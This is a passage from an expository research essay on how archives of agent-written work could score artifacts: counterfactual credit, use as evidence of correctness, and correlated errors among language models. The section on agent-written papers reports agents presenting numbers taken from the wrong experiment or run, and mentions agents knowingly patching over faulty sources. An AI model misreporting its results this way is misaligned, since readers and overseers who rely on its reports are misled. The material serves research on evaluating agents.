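Descendants' results were the better predictor in every column, although on SWE-bench the unweighted lead over SICA is small. Each row also comes from a different family tree, grown by that row's system, so some of the difference may come from the trees rather than the scores. Comparing both scores on the same tree would have been more convincing.

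The practical gains were smaller than the correlations suggest. After 800 test evaluations, the best agent from the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 34 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 32 for DGM and 30 for SICA, which hit repeated errors partway through. All three had started from an agent that solved 24. On Polyglot, the best agents reached 30.5%, 27.1% and 25.4%, in the same order. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also used less than half of DGM's computing time on SWE-bench, but much of that reduction may come from how it schedules its work.

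Early results can inflate this kind of score. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine, many agents passed all of their first ten tests and then did much worse. Several tests ran at once and the easy ones tended to finish first, so agents with few recorded results looked better than they were. The bias almost disappeared after 50 tests. Artifacts in an archive could have the same problem, because an agent that builds something simple on an artifact will usually report back before one that attempts something hard. Most artifacts will never have 50 users, so their scores could stay too high.

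An output in an archive can also have several sources, unlike an agent in a simple family tree, which has one parent. Giving every declared dependency of GitSwarm's best looped-transformer model full credit for its success would also give full credit to the commit that wrongly rejected the winning component. Dividing the credit by the number of sources, as PageRank does, keeps the total from growing but gives a decisive source the same share as an incidental one.

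The most serious weakness is that users' success depends on much besides the source. Suppose that without A, 95% of agents would pass the checks that C and D faced, while without B, only 10% would pass the checks that E, F and G faced. Then A may have contributed nothing, and B may have tripled its users' chances. Strong agents cause a similar problem, because the sources they habitually cite will appear to produce good results. Correcting for this requires knowing how the users would have done without the source.

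### Removing a source

Counterfactual credit measures that difference. In its simplest form, called leave-one-out, one runs the work with all its sources, runs it again without one of them, and subtracts:

LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

Here N is the full set of sources and v is the result, such as an accuracy figure, or 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A positive value means source i improved the result, zero means it was redundant, and a negative value means it made the result worse.

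Leave-one-out fails when sources can replace one another. Suppose either of two proofs of a lemma is enough to complete a theorem. Removing one changes nothing because the other remains, so both get zero credit even though the theorem needs at least one of them. If the theorem instead needs two different lemmas, removing either leaves it incomplete, so each gets full credit for the same success.

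The Shapley value, introduced in 1953 to divide the gains of a group among its members, handles both cases. Imagine adding the sources one at a time in every possible order and noting how much the result improves when source i arrives. The Shapley value of i is its average improvement:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, |S| is the size of the group, and n is the number of sources. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For the interchangeable proofs, whichever comes first gets the credit, so each has a value of 1/2. For the two necessary lemmas, whichever comes last gets the credit, so each also has a value of 1/2.

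Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose using Shapley values to divide credit within teams of language-model agents. They cite three properties that make the division fair: members that contribute equally get equal credit, members that change nothing get none, and the credits add up to the team's result. Under the Shapley value, exact duplicates share the credit. The paper says that an agent that duplicates another's work earns almost nothing, but that is true of leave-one-out, not the Shapley value. In an archive, somebody could exploit this sharing by uploading several copies of an artifact under fake identities.

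The Shapley value also doesn't show how sources relate to each other, since it was 1/2 in both examples even though those relationships were opposite. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* that when contributors interact, no single number for each one can add up to the right value for every possible group, because each one's contribution depends on who else is present. An archive that publishes one quality score per artifact therefore loses information whichever formula it uses.

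### What counterfactual credit has shown in teams of agents

Researchers have so far tested these methods mostly by removing members from teams of agents, rather than by removing artifacts. The largest comparison, *Compositional RL* (Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2026), combined models from five pools using 12 collaboration methods and tested them on 12 datasets. It measured each model's individual score and its leave-one-out contribution to the team. The two had no statistically significant relationship in 12 of the 15 pairings of model pool and method type, and their correlation was at most 0.29 in the other three.

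If artifacts behave like team members, a reviewer's grade of an artifact in isolation may be a poor guide to what it adds to later work. But redundancy could explain some of the result. A strong model in a pool of equally strong models can have a leave-one-out contribution near zero because the others make up for its absence. Feng and colleagues report that their estimates closely tracked exact Shapley values, which makes redundancy less likely to be the whole explanation.

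Ben-Gal and Tong use a small example to show that being chosen is different from contributing. A router, a program that picks one agent's answer to send to the user, chooses agent 1 with probability 0.8 and agent 2 with probability 0.2. If both answers are correct, a rule that credits only the chosen agent gives agent 1 an average credit of 0.8. But without agent 1, the user would still get a correct answer from agent 2. Citation counts have the same fault, because when several artifacts would serve equally well, the one that agents happen to pick gets all the credit.

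Several groups have used counterfactual credit to train agents, and their results give some indication of whether it identifies real contributions. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents in which a Thinker writes out its reasoning and a Solver gives the final answer. They rewarded the Thinker for the difference between the pair's result and the Solver's result when working alone, whereas the usual method, shared reward, rewards both agents for a correct answer. With four base models, their method scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher than shared reward on MATH-500, or 5 to 11 more problems out of 500.

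Results on other tests were mixed. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, one model scored 10 points higher than with shared reward and another scored 12.5 points lower. Li, Tian and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and the method needed extra computation, so the small gains on MATH-500 are weak evidence. They also could not calculate the Solver's contribution by removing it, because without the Solver there is no final answer. An archive would have the same problem with an artifact that everything else depends on, such as the file that loads the data.

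Larger teams may benefit more. Ben-Gal and Tong trained teams on grade-school mathematics problems. With nine agents, a signal based on removal led to faster learning than shared reward, but with three agents, no signal did detectably better than another. This fits their analysis, in which shared reward points each agent in the right direction on average but adds noise from the other agents' luck. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses a Shapley-style signal in teams where a planner directs workers. It reported average improvements of 23.7% over single agents and 14.1% over other multi-agent methods, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang's (2026) survey of credit assignment.

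Feng and colleagues also trained models within teams, and their method produced the best collaborator in 21 of 24 settings. The other team members were fixed, and the team's result without the trainee cancels out of the training formula. The trainee was therefore in effect rewarded for the team's result, and the calculation needed no runs without the trainee. For this reason, the experiment does not show that counterfactual credit beats shared reward.

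### The cost of finding out

With n contributors, leave-one-out takes n + 1 runs, and an exact Shapley value takes 2ⁿ, one for each possible group. GitSwarm's best looped-transformer model has 89 dependencies, so leave-one-out would take 90 runs and an exact Shapley value about 6 × 10²⁶. Because results vary randomly between runs, even leave-one-out can require many more. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of two points and a source adds one point, it takes about 63 runs with the source and 63 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Testing all 89 dependencies this way would take 5,670 runs (63 × 90).

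In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) avoid reruns by analyzing the transcript of a single run. A language model works backwards from the final answer, marking which earlier statements each statement relied on and which agent produced them. The method then finds the smallest groups of agents that could have supported the answer and divides the credit using the Shapley formula. If one agent supplied the key evidence, a second reworded it, and a third wrote the answer from the original, the second gets no credit. This improves on ancestry, which may credit every agent in the chain.

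In a three-agent system for answering medical questions, the method used 85.7% fewer model calls than an exhaustive Shapley calculation. This matches the expected saving from running the system once instead of once for each of the seven non-empty groups of agents. Its ranking of the agents agreed well with the exhaustive one (correlation 0.814). But the method relies on a language model to judge which statements support which. Jiang and colleagues don't claim there is one correct map of these relationships, although different models gave similar results. In more complex teams, they also found agents that contributed little to the answer but could do a lot of damage if they failed.

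Reading transcripts has a deeper limit, which Zhang proves with a simple construction. Applied to an archive, the construction has agents use an artifact whenever some hidden condition holds, which is half the time, and every run succeeds. If the agents that used the artifact would have failed without it, and it would have made no difference to the others, its average effect is +1/2. If the agents that used it would have succeeded anyway, and the others would have failed with it, its average effect is −1/2. The logs are identical in both cases, so no analysis of them can establish even whether the artifact helps or harms on average.

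Zhang also sets out when a rerun gives a valid answer. The experimenter has to restore the same state before the choice, change only that choice, and let both versions continue under the same rules. A Git repository makes part of this easy because it can restore the files as they stood at any commit, but it doesn't restore a website that has since changed or the internal state of the model. If the experimenter instead asks a language model to imagine the run without the source, the model's answer is only a prediction until someone checks it against real reruns.

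An archive could get this kind of evidence without reruns. Ben-Gal and Tong show that when a router chooses at random with known probabilities, ordinary training data is enough to estimate what each agent adds, without generating anything extra. An archive could similarly hide an artifact from a random half of the agents that would otherwise see it in their search results, then compare how often the two halves pass their external checks. This would measure the effect of showing the artifact, not of using it, and the difference would be small if few agents took it up. But it wouldn't confuse a good source with easy tasks or strong users. Even if an archive did this for only a sample of artifacts, it could find out whether its counts, PageRank scores or users' success rates rank them correctly.

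## When use tracks correctness and when it tracks fluency

Records of use are evidence of correctness only if agents use correct and wrong work at different rates. If the rates are the same, no scoring formula can recover information about correctness from the counts. If agents prefer wrong work because it is more fluent, a high count is evidence that the work is wrong.

### A model of use as evidence

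Suppose that an archive shows an artifact to several agents, and each exposure ends in use or non-use. Let c be the probability that an agent uses the artifact if it is correct, and w the probability if it is wrong. Each use multiplies the odds that the artifact is correct by c/w, and each non-use multiplies them by (1 − c)/(1 − w). Statisticians call these factors likelihood ratios. After u uses in x exposures,

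odds after = odds before × (c/w)ᵘ × [(1 − c)/(1 − w)]ˣ⁻ᵘ

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the agents decide independently, but copies of the same model may not. The table applies the formula to an artifact used in 7 of 10 exposures, starting from even odds.

| Use of correct work (c) | Use of wrong work (w) | Ratio for each use | Ratio for each non-use | Product | Probability that the artifact is correct |
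|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 2.00 | 0.57 | 23.9 | 96% |
| 60% | 60% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.55 | 35% |

The same record therefore supports three different conclusions. Someone who assumed rates of 60% and 30% when the true rates were 50% and 60% would report a 96% probability that the artifact is correct, instead of 35%. More data would make the error worse. With 70 uses in 100 exposures, the true probability falls to 0.2%, while the mistaken rates give a probability close to 100%. An archive can guard against this by running an external check on a sample of artifacts and measuring how often agents used the ones that passed and the ones that failed.

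The rates depend on which artifacts agents try and which they keep. Let t₁ be the probability that an agent tries a correct artifact, and t₀ the probability that it tries a wrong one. Trying a wrong artifact reveals the error with probability d, and trying a correct one raises a false alarm with probability f. An agent that believes it has found an error drops the artifact with probability k, and the archive then records no use. This gives

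c = t₁ × (1 − f × k)

w = t₀ × (1 − d × k)

If agents try 60% of both correct and wrong artifacts, and drop the half of the wrong ones that reveal their errors, they reuse 60% of correct artifacts and 30% of wrong ones. If no errors come to light, they reuse 60% of each. If errors stay hidden and plain presentation also reduces the share of correct artifacts that agents try to 50%, they reuse 50% of correct artifacts and 60% of wrong ones.

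Use can still track correctness when agents try wrong work more often than correct work. If they try 50% of correct work and 60% of wrong work, but find and drop half of the wrong artifacts they try, the use rates become 50% and 30%, and 7 uses in 10 exposures imply a 93% probability of correctness. If agents never drop correct work by mistake, correct work has the higher use rate whenever d × k, the share of tried wrong artifacts that they find and drop, is greater than 1 − t₁/t₀, which is 1/6 in this example.

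Use is therefore most informative when errors show up during use (a high d), and when the user bears the consequences of failure and can drop the source (a high k). The archive must also distinguish sources used as support from sources used as warnings, or it will count some rejections as uses. It must also record x, the number of exposures.

### Which errors show up in use

A later agent that imports a function will soon find out if the function crashes or fails a unit test. Code that runs but computes the wrong thing is harder to catch, as with the AgentRxiv programs that printed random accuracy figures. Correct code can also fail if its instructions omit a setting, and the user may then blame the method.

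A proof checker finds invalid steps in a machine-checked proof before anyone uses the result, so later use adds almost no evidence that the steps are valid. The formal statement can still be wrong. *From Output Quality to Auditability* (Qian and Ge, 2026) lists this among the ways that checking can fail. Suppose an agent means to prove a theorem about all networks, but its formal definition leaves out the difficult ones. The checker will accept the proof and later proofs that import the theorem. Even twenty imports would not show that the theorem matches its description.

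An informal proof gives users fewer chances to notice an error. An agent can cite the theorem without reading the proof, and a gap may go unnoticed unless someone works through the faulty step or derives a contradiction. Use also depends on whether there is anything left to build, which is one reason GitSwarm's workers reused programs more than proofs.

A reported number can be misleading even if a rerun reproduces it. Qian and Ge constructed an example in which an agent reports that its method scores 58.1 on a mathematics test, compared with 52.3 for the baseline (the method it is meant to improve on), but the baseline's score comes from an older version of the test. A reviewer who reruns the method will get 58.1 again after 40 minutes of computing time and miss the flaw. Comparing the two configuration files would reveal it in about three seconds.

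Errors in a literature summary are the least likely to be noticed, because a summary can't be tested by running it. An agent has to open the cited sources to find out that they don't support the summary, and agents usually rely on summaries to avoid that work. Onweller and colleagues found that claims unsupported by their cited sources are common.

### Numbers from the wrong experiment

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) measured how often numbers in agent-written papers have errors that a reader would not notice. Nine agents had each worked on 15 open research problems for a benchmark, and an LLM judge had failed 114 of the 135 submissions on research integrity. People often call such failures fabrication, so the researchers checked whether that was accurate by tracing individual numbers back to the agents' files.

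Annotators labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions, and 211 of them were reported results. For 158 of these results, the files contained the value for the quantity the paper described. Another 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and only 6 had no source there. After correcting for how they drew the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed values from the files. One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but in the files that value belonged to the baseline. Another reported an overhead multiplier of 1.57, which appeared in the files only as a running time in seconds.

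Readers can't see these errors from the paper alone, and searching the files may falsely reassure them because the number is there. The table compares how often three automatic checks accept supported and unsupported numbers. The last column shows the likelihood ratio for a number that passes, which is the first rate divided by the second.

| Check | Supported numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
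|---|---|---|---|
| The value appears somewhere in the result files | 100% | 87–95% | about 1.1 |
| An LLM compares the claim with the best-matching entries | 95% | 36% | 2.7 |
| A program checks that the value comes from the right result | 49% | 13% | 3.7 |

The program in the last row compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels on matching entries in the files. It then does the same for ten slightly altered values, and certifies the original only if its match is close enough and better than all ten. For example, it certified an entropy of 0.8749 because the files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". It did not certify a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files, because the best match was a configuration setting. The researchers oversampled certified numbers, so the program's rates in the table are rough.

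The LLM, Claude Opus 5.5, accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers. Using the LLM and the program together was safer. Among the claims not used for tuning, both accepted 52, of which 51 were supported. A refusal by the program is much weaker evidence, since most of the numbers it declined to certify were traceable.

Even a careful reader may check only the headline figures. The benchmark's judge had about 2.4 criteria per submission for tracing numbers, and it gave agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's Sol 5.6 nearly equal integrity ratings. But the program certified 14% of the Opus agent's numbers and 63% of the Sol agent's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that Opus reported its headline figures correctly and was less careful with the rest, but they did not label enough of its numbers to confirm this.

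These figures all come from one benchmark, and a traceable number can still come from a badly designed experiment. Even so, the figures show why citations of a result are weak evidence that it is right. An agent that copies the fidelity of 0.9992 into a comparison table won't notice anything wrong, but an agent that runs the proposed method may get a different value and can then drop the method.

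### Whether the user can drop the source

Finding an error lowers the use rate only if the agent then drops the flawed work. In GitSwarm's architecture research, a worker that adopted a bad component would see its own model's loss rise and could return to an earlier commit. But an agent that must cite a fixed number of papers may have to include one it has found to be wrong. In the example with rates of 60% and 30%, such a rule would raise the recorded use of wrong work back to 60%, even though agents still found half the errors.

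Use is weaker evidence of correctness when agents are only partly free to drop a source. If only half of the agents that find an error drop the source, the use rate for wrong work is 45%, and 7 uses in 10 exposures imply a 74% probability of correctness instead of 96%. This could happen if an agent discovers a fault late in a long run and patches its own work because that takes less effort than starting again. The archive would then record a use, although the agent knew the source was wrong.

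### Support, warnings and exposures

Warnings can also remove the difference between the citation rates of correct and wrong artifacts. Suppose agents cite correct artifacts as support in 60% of exposures. They cite wrong artifacts as support in 30% of exposures and as warnings in another 30%. A counter that doesn't separate support from warnings will record 60% for both. A useful record would separate them and also identify the claim the agent relied on, since a report of a failed experiment can itself be correct.

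An agent's own labels may not reliably show why it cites a work. Liu and colleagues had six models label the purpose of each citation they wrote. Four of them labelled 54% to 75% of their citations as supporting, while the separate judge classified no more than 41% of any model's citations that way. Five of the six labelled fewer than 9% as contrasting. The format in *The Last Human-Written Paper* gives each dependency a type, such as an imported definition or a baseline for comparison. If agents choose the types accurately, they could distinguish work that a paper builds on from work it cites only for contrast.

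The number of exposures matters just as much. Suppose half of all outputs are correct, and agents use correct outputs in 60% of exposures and incorrect ones in 30%. An output used 7 times in 10 exposures then has a 96% chance of being correct, but one used 7 times in 20 has only an 8% chance.

An artifact also gets more attention in some exposures than in others. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) had models choose between two tools with identical descriptions. Two small OpenAI models picked the first tool about 72 percentage points more often than the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the second position in an earlier, exploratory experiment. When a model passes over an artifact in an unfavorable position, this is therefore weak evidence against the artifact, and which position is unfavorable depends on the model.

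### What attracts agents to a source

In Wang's main experiment, when two tools were otherwise equivalent, adding four kinds of empty praise to one description raised that tool's share of choices by 43 to 44 percentage points. A specification that the model could check had about the same effect as a single superlative. Praise never led either model to choose a tool that lacked the required region or language. But GPT-5.4-nano chose tools whose numerical limits were too low 51% of the time when they were praised, up from 16%. In one such case, the task was to email 120 people and the praised tool could reach only three.

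Each trial ended when the model chose a tool, before it could find out whether the tool did the job. The experiment therefore measured how likely the model was to try an artifact, not how likely it was to keep it. If 51% of choices go to unsuitable tools and 49% to suitable ones, users need to find and drop only about 4% of the unsuitable ones to put the suitable ones ahead. A tool that can't send the emails would probably fail visibly, but a misattributed number would cause no visible failure.

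*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park et al., 2026) tested 12 models on web searches for products, hotels and scholarly papers. It measured which websites each model preferred when items met the same requirements and appeared in the same position. It then compared pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement, counting only cases where the model chose exactly one of the two. Models chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a site they preferred and the better item came from a site they avoided. They chose it 19% of the time when they were neutral about both sites, and 2% of the time when the worse item came from the avoided site and the better one from the preferred site.

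Models also chose the same item more often when it was relabelled with a preferred site's name, so the name itself had an effect. If fluent wrong work had a similar advantage over plain correct work, users might have to find and drop up to 53% of the fluent wrong work to cancel it. But a site's name can be a reasonable clue when the search result leaves out details, and Song and colleagues found that supplying the missing information weakened the preference. Their LLM judge also assessed whether items met the request, which differs from assessing whether a paper's claims are true.

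Wording also matters. In *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a model rewrote 504 conference papers in more and less confident language while keeping the content the same. LLM reviewers consistently favored the confident versions, whereas signs of native or non-native English had much less effect. Some of the difference may be a penalty for excessive caution, since the less confident versions had 13.6 hedges per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. LLM judges can have other preferences of this kind. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that two judges preferred longer answers, though a trained reward model did not.

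Authors can exploit such preferences, but only with some kinds of edits. *Think Before Writing* (2026) tested ways of rewriting web pages so that AI search engines would cite them more. Small wording changes did not reliably help. A method that adjusted broader features of the page raised its visibility in citations by 37% to 96%, while quality scores stayed about the same or improved. In the largest case, visibility rose from 5.2% to 10.2%, which someone judging pages by citation counts could mistake for a large improvement in quality.

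Other evidence is more favorable to the models. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) found that relevance to the question influenced older models far more than style did, and that confident wording and references had a neutral or negative effect. In *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026), models seemed to prefer documents rewritten by other models, but the preference disappeared after controlling for how much of the answer each version retained. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compared notes that models and people wrote to correct posts on the social network X. The models' sources were rated somewhat better for factual reporting, averaging 3.48 out of 5 against 3.21 for people's sources, so a preference for established sources can help.

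A bias in a model's ratings may also have no effect on what the model does. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) gave models identical answers and attributed them either to the model itself or to another assistant. The models rated answers labeled as their own about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale, but corrected every wrong answer under both labels. Harder questions, on which the models miss some errors, could still reveal a difference.

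Together, these studies make it likely that presentation affects which artifacts agents try, especially when agents see only a short description and the candidates look alike. The effect on the final record should be small for code with good tests, but it could be large for numbers and summaries, where later use corrects few of the initial choices.

### Improving the conditions

Better descriptions are an easy remedy. When Wang listed capabilities and limits in separate fields and removed the sales text, GPT-5.4-nano's correct choices on numerical limits rose from 49% to 88%. Plain prose without the sales text reached 84%, so removing that text accounted for most of the gain. Warning models that some tools were commercial partners changed the behavior of only one of the five tested.

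Agents can also learn which of their peers to trust. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) first showed that ordinary training doesn't teach this well. A small model saw two peers' answers to five earlier questions, with one peer always right and the other always wrong. It then saw both peers' answers and reasoning on a new question. After training that rewarded correct final answers, the model reached 86.5% accuracy on mathematics problems. When the peers swapped roles on the new question, accuracy fell only to 81.1%, so the model was largely ignoring their records. When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell to 48.7%.

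The method has two steps. The agent first uses only the history to summarize how reliable each peer has been and name the best one. It then answers the new question using that summary and the peers' current answers. Small models also receive a separate reward in training for naming the right peer. On GPQA, with four peers that gave answers but no reasoning, a small Qwen model scored 70.0%, compared with 42.5% for a version trained to combine current answers without the history. The test had only 40 questions, so these scores represent 28 and 17 correct answers. Larger models, which used the method without extra training, had mixed results when their peers were honest. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 92.5% to 85.0% in the same test. The gains were more consistent when some peers were deliberately misleading.

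Trusting a reliable peer lowered accuracy once that peer started getting things wrong, by more than 40% for Gemini 3 Flash. Every main test included one strong peer, which isn't guaranteed in an archive. If agents used this method to choose artifacts, they would probably try correct work more often and wrong work less often. But each use would partly reflect the author's past record, and a newcomer's sound artifact might rarely be tried.

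Correct work may also look faulty because its paper leaves out necessary details, a problem that easier reruns address. *The Last Human-Written Paper* examined 8,921 requirements that experts had listed for reproducing 23 machine-learning papers, and found that the papers fully specified only 45.4% of them. It proposes a package that stores claims, code, raw results and failed attempts in separate, linked files. Agents using these packages correctly answered 93.7% of questions about the research, compared with 72.4% for agents using the papers and any accompanying code.

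The package also helped agents reproduce results. On 150 tasks from 15 papers, the success rate, weighted toward harder tasks, was 64.4% with the package and 57.4% with the paper and its code. The packages contained details from the experts' lists, so the extra information may explain much of the gain. In tests of whether agents could improve on earlier work, those with the package finished ahead on three tasks and behind on two. On one of the tasks where it finished behind, the agent with the package kept to a design recommended in the record, while the agent without the package found a better one.

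These experiments are evidence that packages can reduce false alarms, but they did not test whether agents drop wrong work more often. The paper's proposed review system is meant to help agents do that. After checks of the package's structure and argument, an agent would retest the central claims without seeing the reported results, so it could not copy them. The system would then issue a certificate that later agents could consult before spending computing time.

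Some platforms would require evidence before accepting a result. In *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) present two that they designed in response to Moltbook, where agents' votes had made cryptocurrency promotions highly visible. In ClawdLab, agents work in laboratories with fixed roles. A lead agent is supposed to verify completed work with external tools, such as a proof checker or a service that predicts protein structures, before it calls a vote. Beach.Science is an open forum where contributions earn computing credits if they pass tests of rigor, novelty, reproducibility and usefulness.

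Both platforms exist as prototypes, but Weidener and colleagues illustrate ClawdLab with a single laboratory and don't measure whether its accepted results are more often correct. That laboratory reviewed literature on protein databases, the kind of work that tools are least able to verify. The results also depend heavily on the lead agent, which chooses the tools and decides whether the evidence is sufficient.

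If a platform's check misses an error, a "verified" label could make agents more likely to use the wrong artifact and less likely to question it. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested models on trivia questions with an added note that attributed a wrong answer to a "verified source". In seven of eight models, the note changed between 45% and 88% of answers that had been correct without it.

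## Whether citations by different models count as separate evidence

The 96% probability for an artifact used in 7 of 10 exposures holds only if the ten agents decide independently. Ten copies of one model that read the same summary probably don't. If a confident but wrong summary persuades one copy, it will probably persuade most of the others, and the seven recorded uses will amount to little more than one decision. A high count is therefore strong evidence of quality only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

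Two capable agents will often use the same artifacts because both recognize sound work. Their agreement becomes a problem when one agent's mistake about an artifact makes another agent more likely to make the same mistake.

### The effective number of independent agents

Suppose that n agents judge an artifact, that each judgment has an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical. The average of the n judgments then has an error variance of

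σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of m independent judgments has an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent agents:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With an average correlation of ρ = 0.3, 100 agents count as 100/(1 + 99 × 0.3) = 100/30.7, or about 3.3, independent agents. As the number of agents grows, this effective number approaches an upper limit of 1/ρ, so even a million such agents would count as no more than about 3.33.

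| Average correlation (ρ) | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) applies it to teams of agents. More generally, *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is as informative as a smaller number of independent ones.

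The formula gives a rough correction to the earlier example. With a correlation of 0.3, ten exposures count as about 2.7 independent ones. If we shrink the record to 2.7 exposures and keep the same share of uses, the probability that the artifact is correct falls from 96% to about 70%.

Agents that reason separately can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same evidence. For example, every agent that reads the paper with the misattributed fidelity of 0.9992 sees the same wrong number. Careful reading by many agents could establish what the text implies, but not whether it is true.

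### How often models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of the overlap may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong option.

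These figures are rates of agreement, not values of ρ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average ρ of 0.39 among nine LLM judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. In a small test with 46 difficult science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that all four models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, answered the same six questions wrongly. When models from both companies chose the same wrong answer, they tended to be highly confident in it.

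Using models from different developers is the obvious remedy, but it may help less than one would expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, start from the rates p₁ and p₂ at which two models accept false claims. The rate at which both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and only the second depends on ρ. If each model accepts 30% of false claims, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the rate at which both accept a false claim from 16.6% to 14.5%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and instead lowering both error rates to 25% reduces it to 13.0%.

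Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read the verdicts of 15 models from five families from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the rate at which both models accepted false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. When the researchers used the models' written answers, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. An archive may therefore gain more from better agents than from more varied ones.

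Agents also become more alike when they see one another's work. Bertalanič and Fortuna asked copies of a small model to solve mathematics word problems, then let them revise their answers after reading everyone else's. The correlation between answers rose from 0.51 to 0.78. For 30 agents, the effective number, which here measures how varied their answers were, levelled off at about 1.8, compared with about 6 when they revised without seeing the others' answers. Some of this convergence was useful, since more agents switched from wrong answers to right ones than the reverse. But an agent's agreement adds less separate evidence when it has read the others' conclusions. In these tests, only mixing model families substantially reduced the dependence.

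Agreement between models is much stronger evidence when models that are wrong tend to give different answers. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references from memory and searched for each one in three scholarly databases. Only 16.5% of the titles that just one model produced matched a real publication, compared with 95.6% of those that three or more models produced. Models rarely invent the same title, so agreement is good evidence that a paper exists. It is much weaker evidence that the paper is correct, because several models may choose a real paper for the same bad reason.

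### One preference in eleven models

Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, tested whether different models choose the same papers when they can't see who wrote them or how popular they are. They collected 120 papers with 50 to 500 citations each on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small model to imitate a larger one. For every prompt, a program drew 30 of the papers at random and showed the model their real titles and abstracts with invented author surnames and randomly assigned years, but no venues or citation counts.

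The model then wrote a short review or position piece that cited at most 10 of the 30 papers. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each completed the same 120 prompts, so each model saw every paper about 30 times. As a baseline, the researchers replaced each model's choices with the same number of random picks from the same lists.

If the models picked papers at random, the most cited tenth would receive 15.6% of the citations. In practice, each model's most cited tenth received between 23.3% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 30.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model also left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, whereas random choice would leave almost none.

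When the models were not limited to ten citations, they cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. If an archive lets agents cite freely, their citations may therefore reveal little about which artifacts they prefer. A strict limit would reveal their preferences, but those preferences may be nearly the same for every model.

The researchers measured each model's preference for a paper by how far its citation rate was from chance. These preferences had an average correlation of 0.65 between models, or 0.71 after a correction for noise. A single component, roughly a shared ranking of the papers, explained 68% to 73% of the variation in preferences. Correlations averaged 0.63 to 0.70 between models from different companies, not far below the 0.77 to 0.83 between models from the same company. All eleven models cited the same paper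 in 2.5% of the cases where it appeared. If they had chosen independently, this would have happened about five times in a million.

With a correlation of 0.65, the eleven models' preferences count as about 1.5 independent preferences under the formula. The effective number of judgments about correctness is a separate quantity that depends on how the models' errors correlate. Individual citations also vary more than preferences averaged over 30 exposures. Still, treating citations from eleven models as eleven separate opinions would be a mistake.

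Mixing models removes only the part of the preference that they don't share. Alemohammad and colleagues measured how much more the models' reference lists overlapped than random lists would. An equal mix of all eleven models kept 72% of the average single model's excess, and the best mix they could find kept 55%. Little of that improvement came from diversity, because the best mix used only the three models with the weakest preferences, and the best single model alone kept 60%.

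### What the preference follows

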